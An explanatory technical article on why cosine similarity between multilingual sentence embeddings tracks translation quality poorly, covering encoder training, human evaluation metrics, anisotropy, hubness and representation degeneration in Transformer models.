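# Why cosine similarity between sentence embeddings can misjudge translation quality

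## How cosine similarity is used to score translations

Researchers trust human judges most to evaluate machine translations, but human judges are slow and cost money, so automatic scores are used for much everyday evaluation. Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings is one such score that needs little computation. A neural network called an encoder turns the source sentence and its translation into two vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers called sentence embeddings. The score is the cosine of the angle between them. A value near 1 means that the vectors point in almost the same direction, and users take this as a sign that the translation has kept the meaning of the source.

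Scoring translations by cosine similarity requires no human translation for comparison and no human ratings for training, but good and bad translations often get nearly the same score. One cause is anisotropy, the tendency of many encoders to map even unrelated sentences to vectors that point in similar directions. Another is that a poor translation still shares most of its source's meaning. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of what an encoder does, what human judgements of a translation consist of, and how researchers check encoder-based scores against those judgements.

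### From a sentence to a vector

An encoder first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal et al., 2019) introduced XLM-R, a widely used multilingual encoder with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens for 100 languages. Each token starts with its own vector. The network passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 24 in the larger XLM-R, and each layer updates every token's vector with information from the tokens around it. The result is one contextual vector per token, 1,024 numbers long in this model, so "bank" gets a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

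A sentence of twelve tokens therefore yields twelve vectors, but cosine similarity compares one vector per sentence. Pooling combines the twelve into one, usually by averaging them. Some encoders instead keep only the vector of a special token at the start of every input, and a few take the largest value in each dimension across the token vectors.

Pooling alone does not make a good sentence embedding. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tested BERT, an earlier encoder of the same family, by measuring how well cosines between its pooled vectors matched human rankings of English sentence pairs by similarity. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the special token's vector averaged 29 over seven datasets, and the mean of the token vectors averaged 55. Averages of GloVe vectors, an older kind of word vector that ignores context, scored 61. After further training on pairs of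 sentences, BERT's score rose to 75.

The training task makes the difference. Conneau and colleagues trained XLM-R to predict hidden tokens in ordinary monolingual text, without translation pairs. This task doesn't require the model to represent a whole sentence as one vector, or to place that vector close to the vector of the sentence's translation. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020) report in *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* that, as a result, XLM-R's vectors pick the right translation from a pool of candidates 57.3% of the time across some three dozen languages, compared with 84.4% for LASER, an older encoder trained on translations.

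Their own encoder, LaBSE, learned from 6 billion translation pairs. It takes in each sentence separately (independent encoding) and trains on batches of pairs. For a source sentence x with translation y, the basic loss is

−log [ exp(φ(x, y)) / Σ exp(φ(x, y′)) ]

where φ is the dot product of the two vectors and y′ runs over every translation in the batch, y included. The loss shrinks as the true translation's dot product rises above the others. LaBSE also subtracts a margin of 0.3 from the true pair's score, which forces a wider gap.

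This makes LaBSE very good at finding translations, but it learns by ranking each sentence's translation above translations of other sentences, 4,095 of them per batch, most of which will be about something else entirely. The loss never trains the encoder to rank a good translation above a flawed translation of the same sentence. The training pairs also varied in quality. Feng and colleagues collected them from web pages and set their filter so that human annotators rated 80% of the surviving pairs in a hand-checked sample as good. About one pair in five was therefore a bad translation, but training still pulled its embedding towards that of the source sentence.

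Multilingual E5, introduced in *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), was trained on more varied data. Its two larger versions start from XLM-R. Wang and colleagues then trained them to give similar embeddings to the two texts in each of about a billion pairs: titles with their articles, comments with their replies, questions with their answers, and 160 million translation pairs. Closeness between two embeddings therefore means something like "these texts belong together", and translations are one example.

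### The cosine and the argument built on it

For two vectors u and v, the cosine similarity is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose an encoder produced vectors of only three numbers, with (2, 1, 2) for the source and (2, 2, 1) for the translation. The dot product is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Both vectors have length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so the cosine is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. A sentence with the vector (2, −2, −1) has a dot product of 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 with the source, so its cosine is 0 and the two vectors are at a right angle. Cosine depends only on the vectors' directions, so doubling every number in the translation's vector doesn't change it, because the dot product and the length both double.

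Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but in practice the range of scores differs between encoders. The model card for one version of E5, Hugging Face's *Multilingual-E5-base*, warns that its cosines fall between about 0.7 and 1.0 because of a training setting, and advises users to look at the order of the scores rather than their absolute size. A score of 0.8 from E5 therefore does not indicate the same degree of similarity as 0.8 from LaBSE.

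The case for scoring translations this way rests on two premises and a conclusion.

- A good translation keeps the meaning of its source, and a worse one keeps less of it.
- The vector captures the meaning of the sentence, and does so alike in both languages.
- Therefore a higher cosine means a better translation.

Crone, Power and Weldon (2020), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, thought the conclusion "should be obvious". They used a variant, translating the German output back into English and comparing it with the original sentence.

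A good translation preserves meaning, but quality involves more than that. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, describe the usual division into adequacy, which is how much of the meaning survives, and fluency, which is whether the result reads as proper language. A clumsy sentence can be fully adequate. Yamada (2023), in *Optimizing Machine Translation through Prompt Engineering*, found a related problem with a Japanese idiom about friends who have eaten rice from the same pot. With an OpenAI encoder, the literal "We are friends who ate out of the same pot" scored 0.772, while "We have been through thick and thin together", which Yamada judged right for English readers, scored 0.759.

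Researchers can test whether the vector captures meaning by planting errors in translations. In *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026) paired 1,850 English sentences with a correct Greek translation and a copy containing one error. The best of five encoders gave the correct version the higher cosine in 89.30% of cases, compared with 94.49% for COMETKiwi, a scorer trained on human ratings. This is fair support for the premise that the vector captures meaning, since changing a single word was usually enough to lower the cosine. But the test is easier than ordinary use, where a score has to compare translations that differ in many ways at once and often translate different sentences.

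Testing the conclusion takes human judgements of real translations, and a decision about what to compare the translation with.

### Source or reference

A metric can compare a translation with either the source sentence or a reference, which is a human translation of the same sentence. Scoring from the source alone is called quality estimation (QE). QE is harder for an encoder because it has to produce similar vectors for matching sentences in different languages, whereas a translation and its reference are in the same language. BERTScore, a well-known reference-based metric, matches the translation's token vectors with those of the reference instead of reducing each sentence to one vector.

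References cost money, though, and each is only one of many valid translations. They have also become less dependable as a standard. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) analyzed expert error annotations from WMT, the yearly machine translation conference whose test sets supply much of the field's data. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Across all the campaigns, between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one error. For its 2026 scoring task, WMT (2026) made references optional and drew them from machine output that people had corrected or that an automatic process had selected and reviewed.

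*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that three plain reference-based metrics, including BERTScore, outranked the trained scorers on individual segments. The organisers called the result surprising and said it needed more analysis.

### Human scores and agreement with them

Human judges score translations in several ways. In direct assessment, a judge gives one number from 0 to 100, and researchers often rescale each judge's numbers to adjust for strict and lenient judges. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained experts mark every error and label its type and severity. The usual formula subtracts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, so a segment with two major errors and one minor error scores −11. Error Span Annotation combines elements of both methods. Judges mark the errors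 without classifying them, then give a number from 0 to 100. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that an MQM segment costs up to about ten times as much as a direct assessment.

None of these ratings is precise. When Kocmi and colleagues had their own experts repeat an MQM annotation of English–German output, the experts marked 0.53 errors per segment, compared with 3.37 by WMT's annotators. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that crowd workers' ratings correlated poorly with expert MQM scores. The direct assessments that Crone and colleagues used include a mean score of 87 for a German sentence that amounts to "Wakan Tanka is a Wakan Tanka Wakan Tanka", although the English original was about religious beliefs before 1890.

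An automatic score is useful to the extent that it agrees with human judgements, and the simplest measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation. It is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. A few translations with extreme scores can inflate it. Spearman's correlation reduces this effect by replacing each score with its rank. Kendall's tau compares how the metric and the judges order each pair of translations. If they agree on eight pairs out of ten and disagree on two, tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The choice of correlation can change which metric looks better. For 60 translations of the ancient physician Galen, *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation with expert scores of 0.75 for BERTScore and 0.60 for the trained metric COMET. The Spearman correlations are 0.43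 for BERTScore and 0.51 for COMET, though with so few translations the margins of error overlap.

When a score only needs to separate acceptable translations from unacceptable ones, it can be evaluated with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable translation scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. Suppose three acceptable translations have cosines of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86, and two unacceptable ones have 0.89 and 0.80. The acceptable translation scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.67, compared with an expected 0.5 for random scores. Like the rank correlations, AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same whether they are spread across the whole scale or clustered near the top.

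How much text each score covers also matters. At the segment level, a metric judges one sentence or short passage at a time. At the system level, researchers average the segment scores of each translation system and compare the averages, which cancels out much of the random error. A metric's correlation with human scores can differ widely between the two levels. On WMT's 2021 English–Czech data, METEOR-NEXT, an older metric based on matching words and paraphrases, had a correlation of 0.98 for systems and 0.24 for segments, according to *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings* (Barančíková and Bojar, 2025).

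In the same study, Barančíková and Bojar correlated the cosine similarity between source and translation with human direct assessment scores for English–Czech translations from 2021 and 2022. The Pearson correlation was 0.04 in the first year and 0.01 in the second for Multilingual E5, and 0.03 and 0.06 for LaBSE. Comparing the translation with the reference instead gave higher but still weak correlations, at 0.29 and 0.26 for E5 and 0.11 and 0.19 for LaBSE. Noise in the human scores cannot be the main explanation, because COMETKiwi, which also works from the source alone, reached 0.67 and 0.49 on segments from the same two years. Crone and colleagues had also found a weak correlation with their round-trip version, at 0.07 for their first encoder.

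### Why people use it anyway

*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) shows why cosine scoring is attractive. Skórski wanted to study moral language in Polish, but no one had released a corpus with moral annotations for any Slavic language, so he had Anthropic's Claude translate about 50,000 annotated English social media posts for roughly 200 dollars. Expert annotation of the output would have cost many times more. LaBSE is free, covers more than 100 languages and can score every post. The mean cosine similarity between post and translation was 0.889, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs and a threshold of 0.80 that Skórski describes as a widely accepted mark of strong equivalence.

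Barančíková and Bojar's figures for LaBSE on the 2022 Czech data are almost the same: 0.88 between sources and their human references, and 0.31 when they shuffled the pairs. Yet on that data LaBSE's cosine with the source was almost unrelated to which translations people preferred. A mean of 0.889 is good evidence that the Polish posts are translations of the English ones, but not of how good the translations are. Skórski did have other evidence of their quality. A language model graded about 200 posts from each part of the corpus, and classifiers for moral content did almost as well on the Polish text as on the English. The classifiers are the more relevant check for his purpose.

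Other researchers have relied on cosine similarity alone. *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (2025) tests language models on logic problems in several languages. It checks the translations by averaging LaBSE cosine similarity over 100 pairs per language, with averages from 0.811 for Arabic to 0.912 for French. On that basis, it attributes differences in accuracy mainly to the models and not to translation noise. But a lower average may occur because the encoder represents a language less well, just as easily as because the translations are worse.

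Kokborok, a language of northeast India missing from LaBSE's training data, is an extreme case. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.287 for 24,999 machine-made sentence pairs, about what LaBSE gives unrelated Czech and English sentences. Manual inspection found acceptable translations at every score, including below 0.1. A filter set at 0.6 would have discarded 90% of the pairs.

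## Anisotropy and how it is measured

LaBSE gives unrelated Czech and English sentences an average cosine of about 0.31. If an encoder spread its embeddings evenly over all directions, that average would be close to 0. Researchers call an even spread isotropic and an uneven one anisotropic. Evenness can be defined by the directions of the vectors or by their variance, and the same encoder can look uneven by one definition and fairly even by the other.

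### Directions and variance

Dividing every embedding by its length puts them all on a sphere of radius 1. The embeddings are isotropic in direction if they cover this sphere evenly. Two random embeddings then have a cosine near 0, with deviations of around 1/√d for embeddings of d numbers, according to *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026). For d = 768, a common size, that is roughly 0.04.

The usual test is to draw random pairs of texts and average their cosines, which gives the encoder's baseline similarity. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, give an exact expression for it. For n embeddings of length 1 with sum s, the average cosine over all pairs is

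(s · s − n) / (n(n − 1))

The dot product s · s is the sum of the cosines of all pairs, including the n pairs of an embedding with itself, which each have cosine 1. Subtracting n removes those, and dividing by n(n − 1), the number of remaining pairs, gives the average. For large n, this is almost exactly the squared length of the average embedding. A baseline of 0.81 means that the average embedding has length 0.9, which is possible only if nearly all the embeddings point in roughly the same direction.

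Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, instead define isotropy by variance. Embeddings are isotropic if their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together, is a multiple of the identity matrix. This means the embeddings spread equally in every direction around their average. The simplest check is the share of total variance along the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most. In an isotropic cloud with 768 dimensions, that share would be 0.13%.

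IsoScore uses all the directions. If λ₁ to λ_d are the variances along the d principal directions, the score simplifies to

K = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

IsoScore = (K − 1) / (d − 1)

K is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud spreads evenly, so the score runs from 0 for a line to 1 for a ball.

A two-dimensional example shows how far the measures can disagree. Suppose an encoder places a quarter of its embeddings at each of four points.

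| Cloud | The four points | Baseline similarity | Variance in top direction | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the origin, round | (9, 0), (11, 0), (10, 1), (10, −1) | 0.995 | 50% | 1 |
| Centred on the origin, stretched | (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1), (−10, −1) | 0 | 99% | 0.02 |

The round cloud is perfectly isotropic by variance, since its direction of greatest variance accounts for 50% of the total, the lowest share possible in two dimensions. Yet every pair of its points has a cosine of at least 0.98, because all the points lie in nearly the same direction from the origin. In the stretched cloud, half of the pairs have cosines of 0.98 or more and the other half −0.98 or less. The average is 0, as it would be for evenly spread directions, although the points all lie close to one of two opposite directions.

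Rudman and colleagues conclude that the average random cosine does not measure isotropy, because subtracting the average vector from every embedding brings that cosine to about 0 without changing the variance. They are right about isotropy in the mathematical sense. But cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so the embedding cloud's distance from the origin affects every score, and the average random cosine is the more direct warning for someone reading cosines. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) uses the random cosine to measure how well individual vectors stand apart and IsoScore to measure how much of the space they fill.

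### Random words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) made the first broad measurement of anisotropy in models that give a word a different vector in each context. He compared BERT, ELMo (an older recurrent network) and GPT-2 (trained to predict the next word). He took sentences from the semantic similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, in which the same words appear in many contexts. For each layer of each model, he estimated the average cosine between random words from a sample of 1,000 word vectors.

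In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in the twelfth and last layer. BERT and ELMo also had averages above 0, generally higher in later layers, though BERT's second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last. The only layer in the three models without an average above 0 was ELMo's input layer, whose vectors depend on a word's spelling and not on its context. However, *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) found that in almost all the language models it covered, most cosines between input vectors were positive, sometimes by a wide margin.

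Ethayarajh measured how much context changes a word's vector by averaging the cosines between the word's vectors in different sentences. He then subtracted a baseline, the average cosine between random words in the same layer. If a word's average is 0.95 and the baseline is 0.99, the adjusted value is −0.04. The word's own vectors are then less alike than those of unrelated words, so context must change them a great deal, although 0.95 alone would suggest that it changes them very little. After this adjustment, in GPT-2, words from the same sentence were no more similar than words picked at random.

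Skórski obtained a mean cosine of 0.889 for translations with LaBSE, about 0.59 above his baseline of 0.30 for random pairs. If the baseline were 0.85, the same score would be only about 0.04 above it.

Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, applied the subtraction to 1,012 sentences in 12 African languages. For each pair of languages, they computed the average cosine between translations minus the average over all pairings of sentences across the two languages. This gap was small in all three encoders they tested, with a largest mean of 0.035. Within each encoder, language pairs with larger gaps tended to do better when the researchers trained a model to recognise names in one language and tested it in the other, with rank correlations from 0.37 to 0.60. When they pooled the three encoders, the correlation became −0.18, because the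 encoder with the largest gaps had the worst name recognition. Subtracting a baseline makes a score easier to interpret, but it doesn't make scores comparable across encoders.

Rudman and colleagues also doubt the early figures. Using 250,000 random pairs, they found contextual models to be much more isotropic, by average cosine, than earlier studies had found with as few as 1,000 pairs. They attribute the difference to sampling noise. But if individual cosines have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 1,000 of them has a standard error of about 0.006, so noise is probably too small to explain a large difference. Differences in the texts, or in how the researchers sampled words, seem more likely.

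### From word vectors to sentence vectors

Translation scores compare sentences, so what matters is whether anisotropy survives pooling. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token vector as the sum of a part μ that all tokens share and a random part of its own. Averaging n tokens leaves μ exactly as it was. The random parts point in different directions and partly cancel, so that their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For two unrelated sentences of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is about

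1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

where ρ is the average squared length of a token's own part divided by the squared length of μ. If the two parts are equally long, ρ is 1 and two random tokens have a cosine of 0.5. Two unrelated sentences of ten tokens each already reach 0.91, and at 40 tokens each they reach 0.98. Averaging can turn moderate anisotropy between words into severe anisotropy between sentences.

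Liu and Shu tested how length affects cosine similarity in real text. They took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words, cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words, and averaged the cosines between different comments at each length. From 10 to 150 words, the average rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, an encoder not trained for sentence similarity, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, which was. With a third encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no clear trend.

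The rise for DeBERTa is smaller than the formula predicts. Given 0.904 at ten words, the formula predicts about 0.993 at 150. A likely reason for the gap is that the tokens of one text are not independent draws. They share the text's subject, and averaging preserves whatever they share.

How much information about a text is lost in pooling depends on the encoder's training. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, compared encoders before and after contrastive training, which pulls matching texts together and pushes others apart, and which LaBSE and E5 also received. They measured how often two texts have similar averages although their token vectors are spread differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, this loss averaged 0.396 for BERT and 0.018 for GTE-base, an encoder built on BERT. GTE's token vectors cluster tightly around the average of their own text, so averaging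 loses little information. Contrastive training doesn't always reduce the loss, which rose from 0.242 for MiniLM to 0.313 for its contrastively trained version, all-MiniLM-L12-v2.

Because of the length effect, a long sentence can score higher than a short one for reasons unrelated to translation quality. Mitra and Kumar encoded 442 English–French and 428 English–German sentence pairs from WMT with the language model Mistral-7B. The ratio of the two sentences' token counts explained 23% of the variation in cosine for French and 33% for German. This only partly supports their formula, which depends on both lengths, not on their ratio. A translation much shorter than its source may also have left something out, so the ratio may partly reflect quality.

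### Measurements on current encoders

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured nineteen encoders on seven datasets of short, mostly English texts. His main measure is the share of variance in the single most variable coordinate, rather than in the first principal component. Of the six encoders in the table, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B are plain language models, BERT is a plain encoder, and the other three have had contrastive training.

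| Encoder | Baseline similarity | Variance in top coordinate | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% | 0.002 |
| BERT-base | 0.549 | 1.5% | 0.064 |
| Multilingual-E5-large | 0.707 | 0.2% | 0.116 |
| BGE-base | 0.316 | 0.3% | 0.152 |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% | 0.222 |

GPT-2 is anisotropic by every measure. Its sentence vectors effectively use only about two of their 768 dimensions. Multilingual E5 is closer to the round cloud far from the origin, with a high baseline but no dominant coordinate. Its baseline is higher than Qwen's, but the share of variance in one coordinate is 75 times as large in Qwen. Four Turkish encoders measured in *MoganBert-TR* (2026) show a milder form of the E5 pattern. Their average cosines between random sentence pairs ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, but the first principal component held only 6% to 9% of the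 variance.

Contrastive training doesn't guarantee a low baseline cosine. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* reports that one E5 model gave 82.6% of sentence pairs a cosine of at least 0.8 on the test set of a standard English similarity benchmark, where human ratings of the pairs run from 0 to 5. Skórski's threshold of 0.80 for strong equivalence would be nearly meaningless with that encoder. An encoder with a high baseline can still be useful, however. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found average cosines of about 0.8 for E5-large, 0.4 for BGE-large and 0.2 for all-mpnet, and describes the three as broadly comparable in practical use.

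The baseline also depends on the texts. Parupudi's figure for all-mpnet is 0.016, but Liu and Shu got 0.111 on comments from two political forums, and the 0.2 from Gao and colleagues comes from arXiv papers and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Sentences from one book or forum share a subject and a style, so even random pairs of them are somewhat related. A baseline for judging translation scores should therefore be computed on the same material, for example by shuffling the translations among their sources, as Barančíková and Bojar did.

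### Low dimensionality and hubness

Low intrinsic dimensionality often occurs with anisotropy, but each can occur without the other. Embeddings have low intrinsic dimensionality when they lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Points spread evenly around a circle centred on the origin have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number is enough to locate each point, yet they are isotropic in the circle's plane and have a baseline cosine similarity of 0. Conversely, Rudman and colleagues stretched a two-dimensional cloud of points until one direction had 75 times the variance of the other, and its estimated intrinsic dimension stayed at 2.

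Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, found that encoders with similar intrinsic dimensions can differ in isotropy. On 10,000 Wikipedia texts, E5-small and E5-large had intrinsic dimensions of 41.6 and 42.4, but their IsoScores, which measure isotropy, were 0.44 and 0.20. Both intrinsic dimensions are far below the number of components in the vectors, which is 1,024 for E5-large.

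Hubness is the tendency of a few texts, called hubs, to be near neighbours of many others. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, counted how often each text appears among the ten nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always ten, but a hub can appear more than a hundred times while many texts never appear. Nielsen and Hansen summarised the counts by their skewness, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution.

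Hubs can form without any anisotropy. When Nielsen and Hansen drew random points from a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, skewness rose with the number of dimensions, up to 11.62. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that all distances become nearly equal in high dimensions, so a point slightly closer to the centre becomes the nearest neighbour of many others. When Nielsen and Hansen scaled the points to length 1, which puts them all equally far from the centre, skewness dropped to 0.37. Embeddings spread perfectly evenly across directions would therefore produce few hubs under cosine similarity.

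Real embeddings can have many hubs even when the baseline is close to 0. On a collection of newsgroup posts, the skewness was 11.53 for all-mpnet-base-v2 and 11.45 for all-MiniLM-L12-v2, although Parupudi's baselines for these encoders are below 0.02. On news articles, the skewness was under 2 for both.

Hubness does the most harm when a program searches a pool of sentences for the right translation, because a hub can be closer to the source than the true translation is. It can also distort the score of a single pair, since a translation whose embedding is a hub will have a fairly high cosine with many sources besides its own. Idris and colleagues correct for anisotropy by subtracting one baseline for the whole language pair, and for hubness by using CSLS, which penalises each sentence by its own average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language.

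## Representation degeneration: how training pushes vectors into a cone

In GPT-2's last layer, the vectors of random words have an average cosine of nearly 1. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation based on how text generators learn, which much later work builds on or disputes.

Gao and colleagues trained a translation model on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs. The model was a Transformer, the same network design as GPT-2, BERT and XLM-R, with a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Almost every pair of its token vectors had a positive cosine, and in a two-dimensional projection the vectors lay in a narrow cone to one side of the origin. They called this pattern representation degeneration. Word2Vec vectors and the output vectors of a small network that classifies handwritten digits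 instead spread around the origin in all directions.

People also use "degeneration" for text generators that get stuck repeating a phrase, as in the "Wakan Tanka" translation in Crone and colleagues' data. That repetition is a fault in the text, and it depends considerably on how a program picks words from the model's probabilities. Representation degeneration concerns where the vectors lie, and a model can have it and still write well. The translation model whose vectors formed a cone scored as well as the published version of the same design.

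### The pull and the push

A generator produces one token at a time. At each position the network condenses the preceding text, and in translation the source sentence too, into a vector h called the hidden state. Every token k in the vocabulary has an output embedding w_k, and the model computes the token's probability with the softmax function:

p(k) = exp(h · w_k) / Σ exp(h · w_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Maximum-likelihood training minimises −log p(y), where y is the token that actually came next. LaBSE's loss has the same form, with candidate translations in place of candidate words.

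Many generators also use weight tying, in which one table of vectors supplies both the input embeddings for the first layer and the output embeddings for the last. Tying saves parameters, but the same vector must then represent a word's meaning as an input and separate that word from all others as an output.

A training step of size η on one hidden state changes the output embeddings like this:

w_y ← w_y + η (1 − p(y)) h

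w_k ← w_k − η p(k) h, for every other token k

Each training step moves the correct token's embedding towards the hidden state h. It moves every other token's embedding directly away from h, by an amount proportional to the probability the model gave that token.

Suppose a vocabulary has three words, with "house" at (0, 0), "ibex" at (0, 1) and "quoin" at (0, −1). The hidden state is (3, 0), the next word is "house", and the learning rate η is 1. All three dot products are 0, so each word has a probability of 1/3. The training step moves "house" by 2/3 of the hidden state, to (2, 0), and moves the other two words by 1/3 of it in the opposite direction, to (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The cosine between "ibex" and "quoin" rises from −1 to 0, although neither word occurred and the update did not depend on their meanings.

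If the same context came up again, the model would give "ibex" a probability of only about 0.0001, and the push would be about 0.0004. Pushes shrink as a word becomes less probable, but they never reach zero.

The pull on the correct word is always as large as all the pushes on the other words combined, in this example (2, 0) against two pushes of (−1, 0). Where a word ends up therefore depends on how often it is the correct answer. Suppose a model with 37,000 tokens starts by giving each the same probability. Over a million positions, a token receives pushes that add up to about 27 times a typical hidden state. A token that occurs once in those positions gets a single pull, while the word "is", which Gao and colleagues put at about 1% of their data, gets 10,000. Word frequencies are so uneven that most tokens are rarer than average, so for most words the pushes outweigh the pulls early in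 training.

### Why rare words end up together

The pushes add up only if the hidden states point broadly the same way, since pushes from h and −h cancel. Gao and colleagues stated this condition exactly for the extreme case of a token that never appears in the training text, and so only receives pushes, with all other parameters held fixed.

A direction v is uniformly negative if v · h < 0 for every hidden state h. If such a direction exists, moving the embedding of a token absent from the training data further along v always lowers the token's probability at every position. The best embedding for that token is therefore infinitely far from the origin.

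Their second theorem is that there is a uniformly negative direction exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the hidden states. In two dimensions, the convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. With hidden states at (3, 1), (2, −1) and (1, 2), the hull lies to the right of the origin, and (−1, 0) has a negative dot product with all three. Adding a fourth hidden state at (−3, −1) puts the origin inside the hull, halfway between the first point and the new one. No direction is then uniformly negative, because any v with a negative dot product with (3, 1) has a positive one with (−3, −1).

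The general proof follows the same idea. If the origin lies in the convex hull of the hidden states, it is a weighted average of them, so the same weighted average of their dot products with v is 0, and the dot products can't all be negative. If the origin lies outside the hull, a flat boundary through the origin leaves the whole hull strictly on one side, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing away from the hull, is uniformly negative.

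Gao and colleagues argue that the condition nearly always holds in models with layer normalisation, a common step before the softmax. This step shifts each hidden state so that its coordinates average 0 and rescales it, which places all hidden states on one flat sheet through the origin. The network then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned offset, which moves the sheet. The moved sheet passes through the origin only if the ratios of offset to factor happen to sum to exactly 0.

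A sheet that barely misses the origin also satisfies the theorem, but the pushes in the shared direction could then be very weak. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020) report better evidence in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*. In their language models, the dot product of two hidden states was almost always positive. If every pair has a positive dot product, the reverse of any hidden state is a uniformly negative direction.

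Real vocabularies contain rare words, not absent ones, and the third theorem covers the difference. Let ε be the share of sentences that contain a given word. The loss for that word's embedding is (1 − ε) times the loss on sentences without it plus ε times the loss on sentences with it. On sentences without it, the word behaves like an absent one. If x* is the best embedding for those sentences alone and x*_ε the best for all sentences, then

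‖x* − x*_ε‖² ≤ 4εB / (α − ε(α + β))

provided that ε is less than α/(α + β). Here α measures how sharply the loss without the word curves upwards around its minimum, β limits how sharply the loss with the word can curve downwards, and B limits that loss's size. If all three are 1, a word in one sentence out of a thousand lies at most 0.06 from where an absent word would lie. For a word in one sentence out of ten the limit is 0.71.

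Two rare words are both missing from nearly all sentences, so their embeddings have nearly identical losses and therefore nearly identical best positions. The first two theorems alone would allow absent words to drift apart along different uniformly negative directions. The bound requires a loss that curves upwards in every direction, and Gao and colleagues give no values of α, β and B for a real model. They also vary one embedding at a time, whereas in training all the parameters change at once.

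The role of word frequency has support from a different argument. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, start from an approximation for well-trained models:

h · w_x ≈ PMI(x, c) + log p(x) + λ

The first term measures how much more often token x occurs in context c than expected by chance, p(x) is the token's overall frequency, and λ is the same for every token. If one word has a frequency of 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million, the natural logarithms of their frequencies differ by 9.2. In a context with no special connection to either word, the rarer one therefore needs a dot product about 9 lower. Unless the model stores a separate offset for each word, the vectors have to encode frequency for the predictions to be right.

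Li and colleagues also measured BERT's token vectors and found that the 100 most frequent tokens had an average length of 0.95, compared with 1.45 for the rarest group, as one would expect if training pushes rare words outwards. But the average distance to a token's three nearest neighbours also rose with rarity, from 0.77 to 1.30, which fits poorly with the idea that rare words crowd together. The vectors may still lie in a cone, because long vectors can point in similar directions and be far apart. The distances and dot products that Li and colleagues reported don't settle this, because both depend on the vectors' lengths as well as the angles between them.

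### A penalty on cosines

Since the cone consists of high cosines, Gao and colleagues added their average to the training loss:

L = L_ML + (γ / N²) Σ ŵ_i · ŵ_j

L_ML is the usual loss, N is the vocabulary size, ŵ is an output embedding scaled to length 1, and γ is set to 1. The sum runs over all pairs of different tokens. The added term is almost exactly the baseline similarity of the vocabulary, so it takes little computation.

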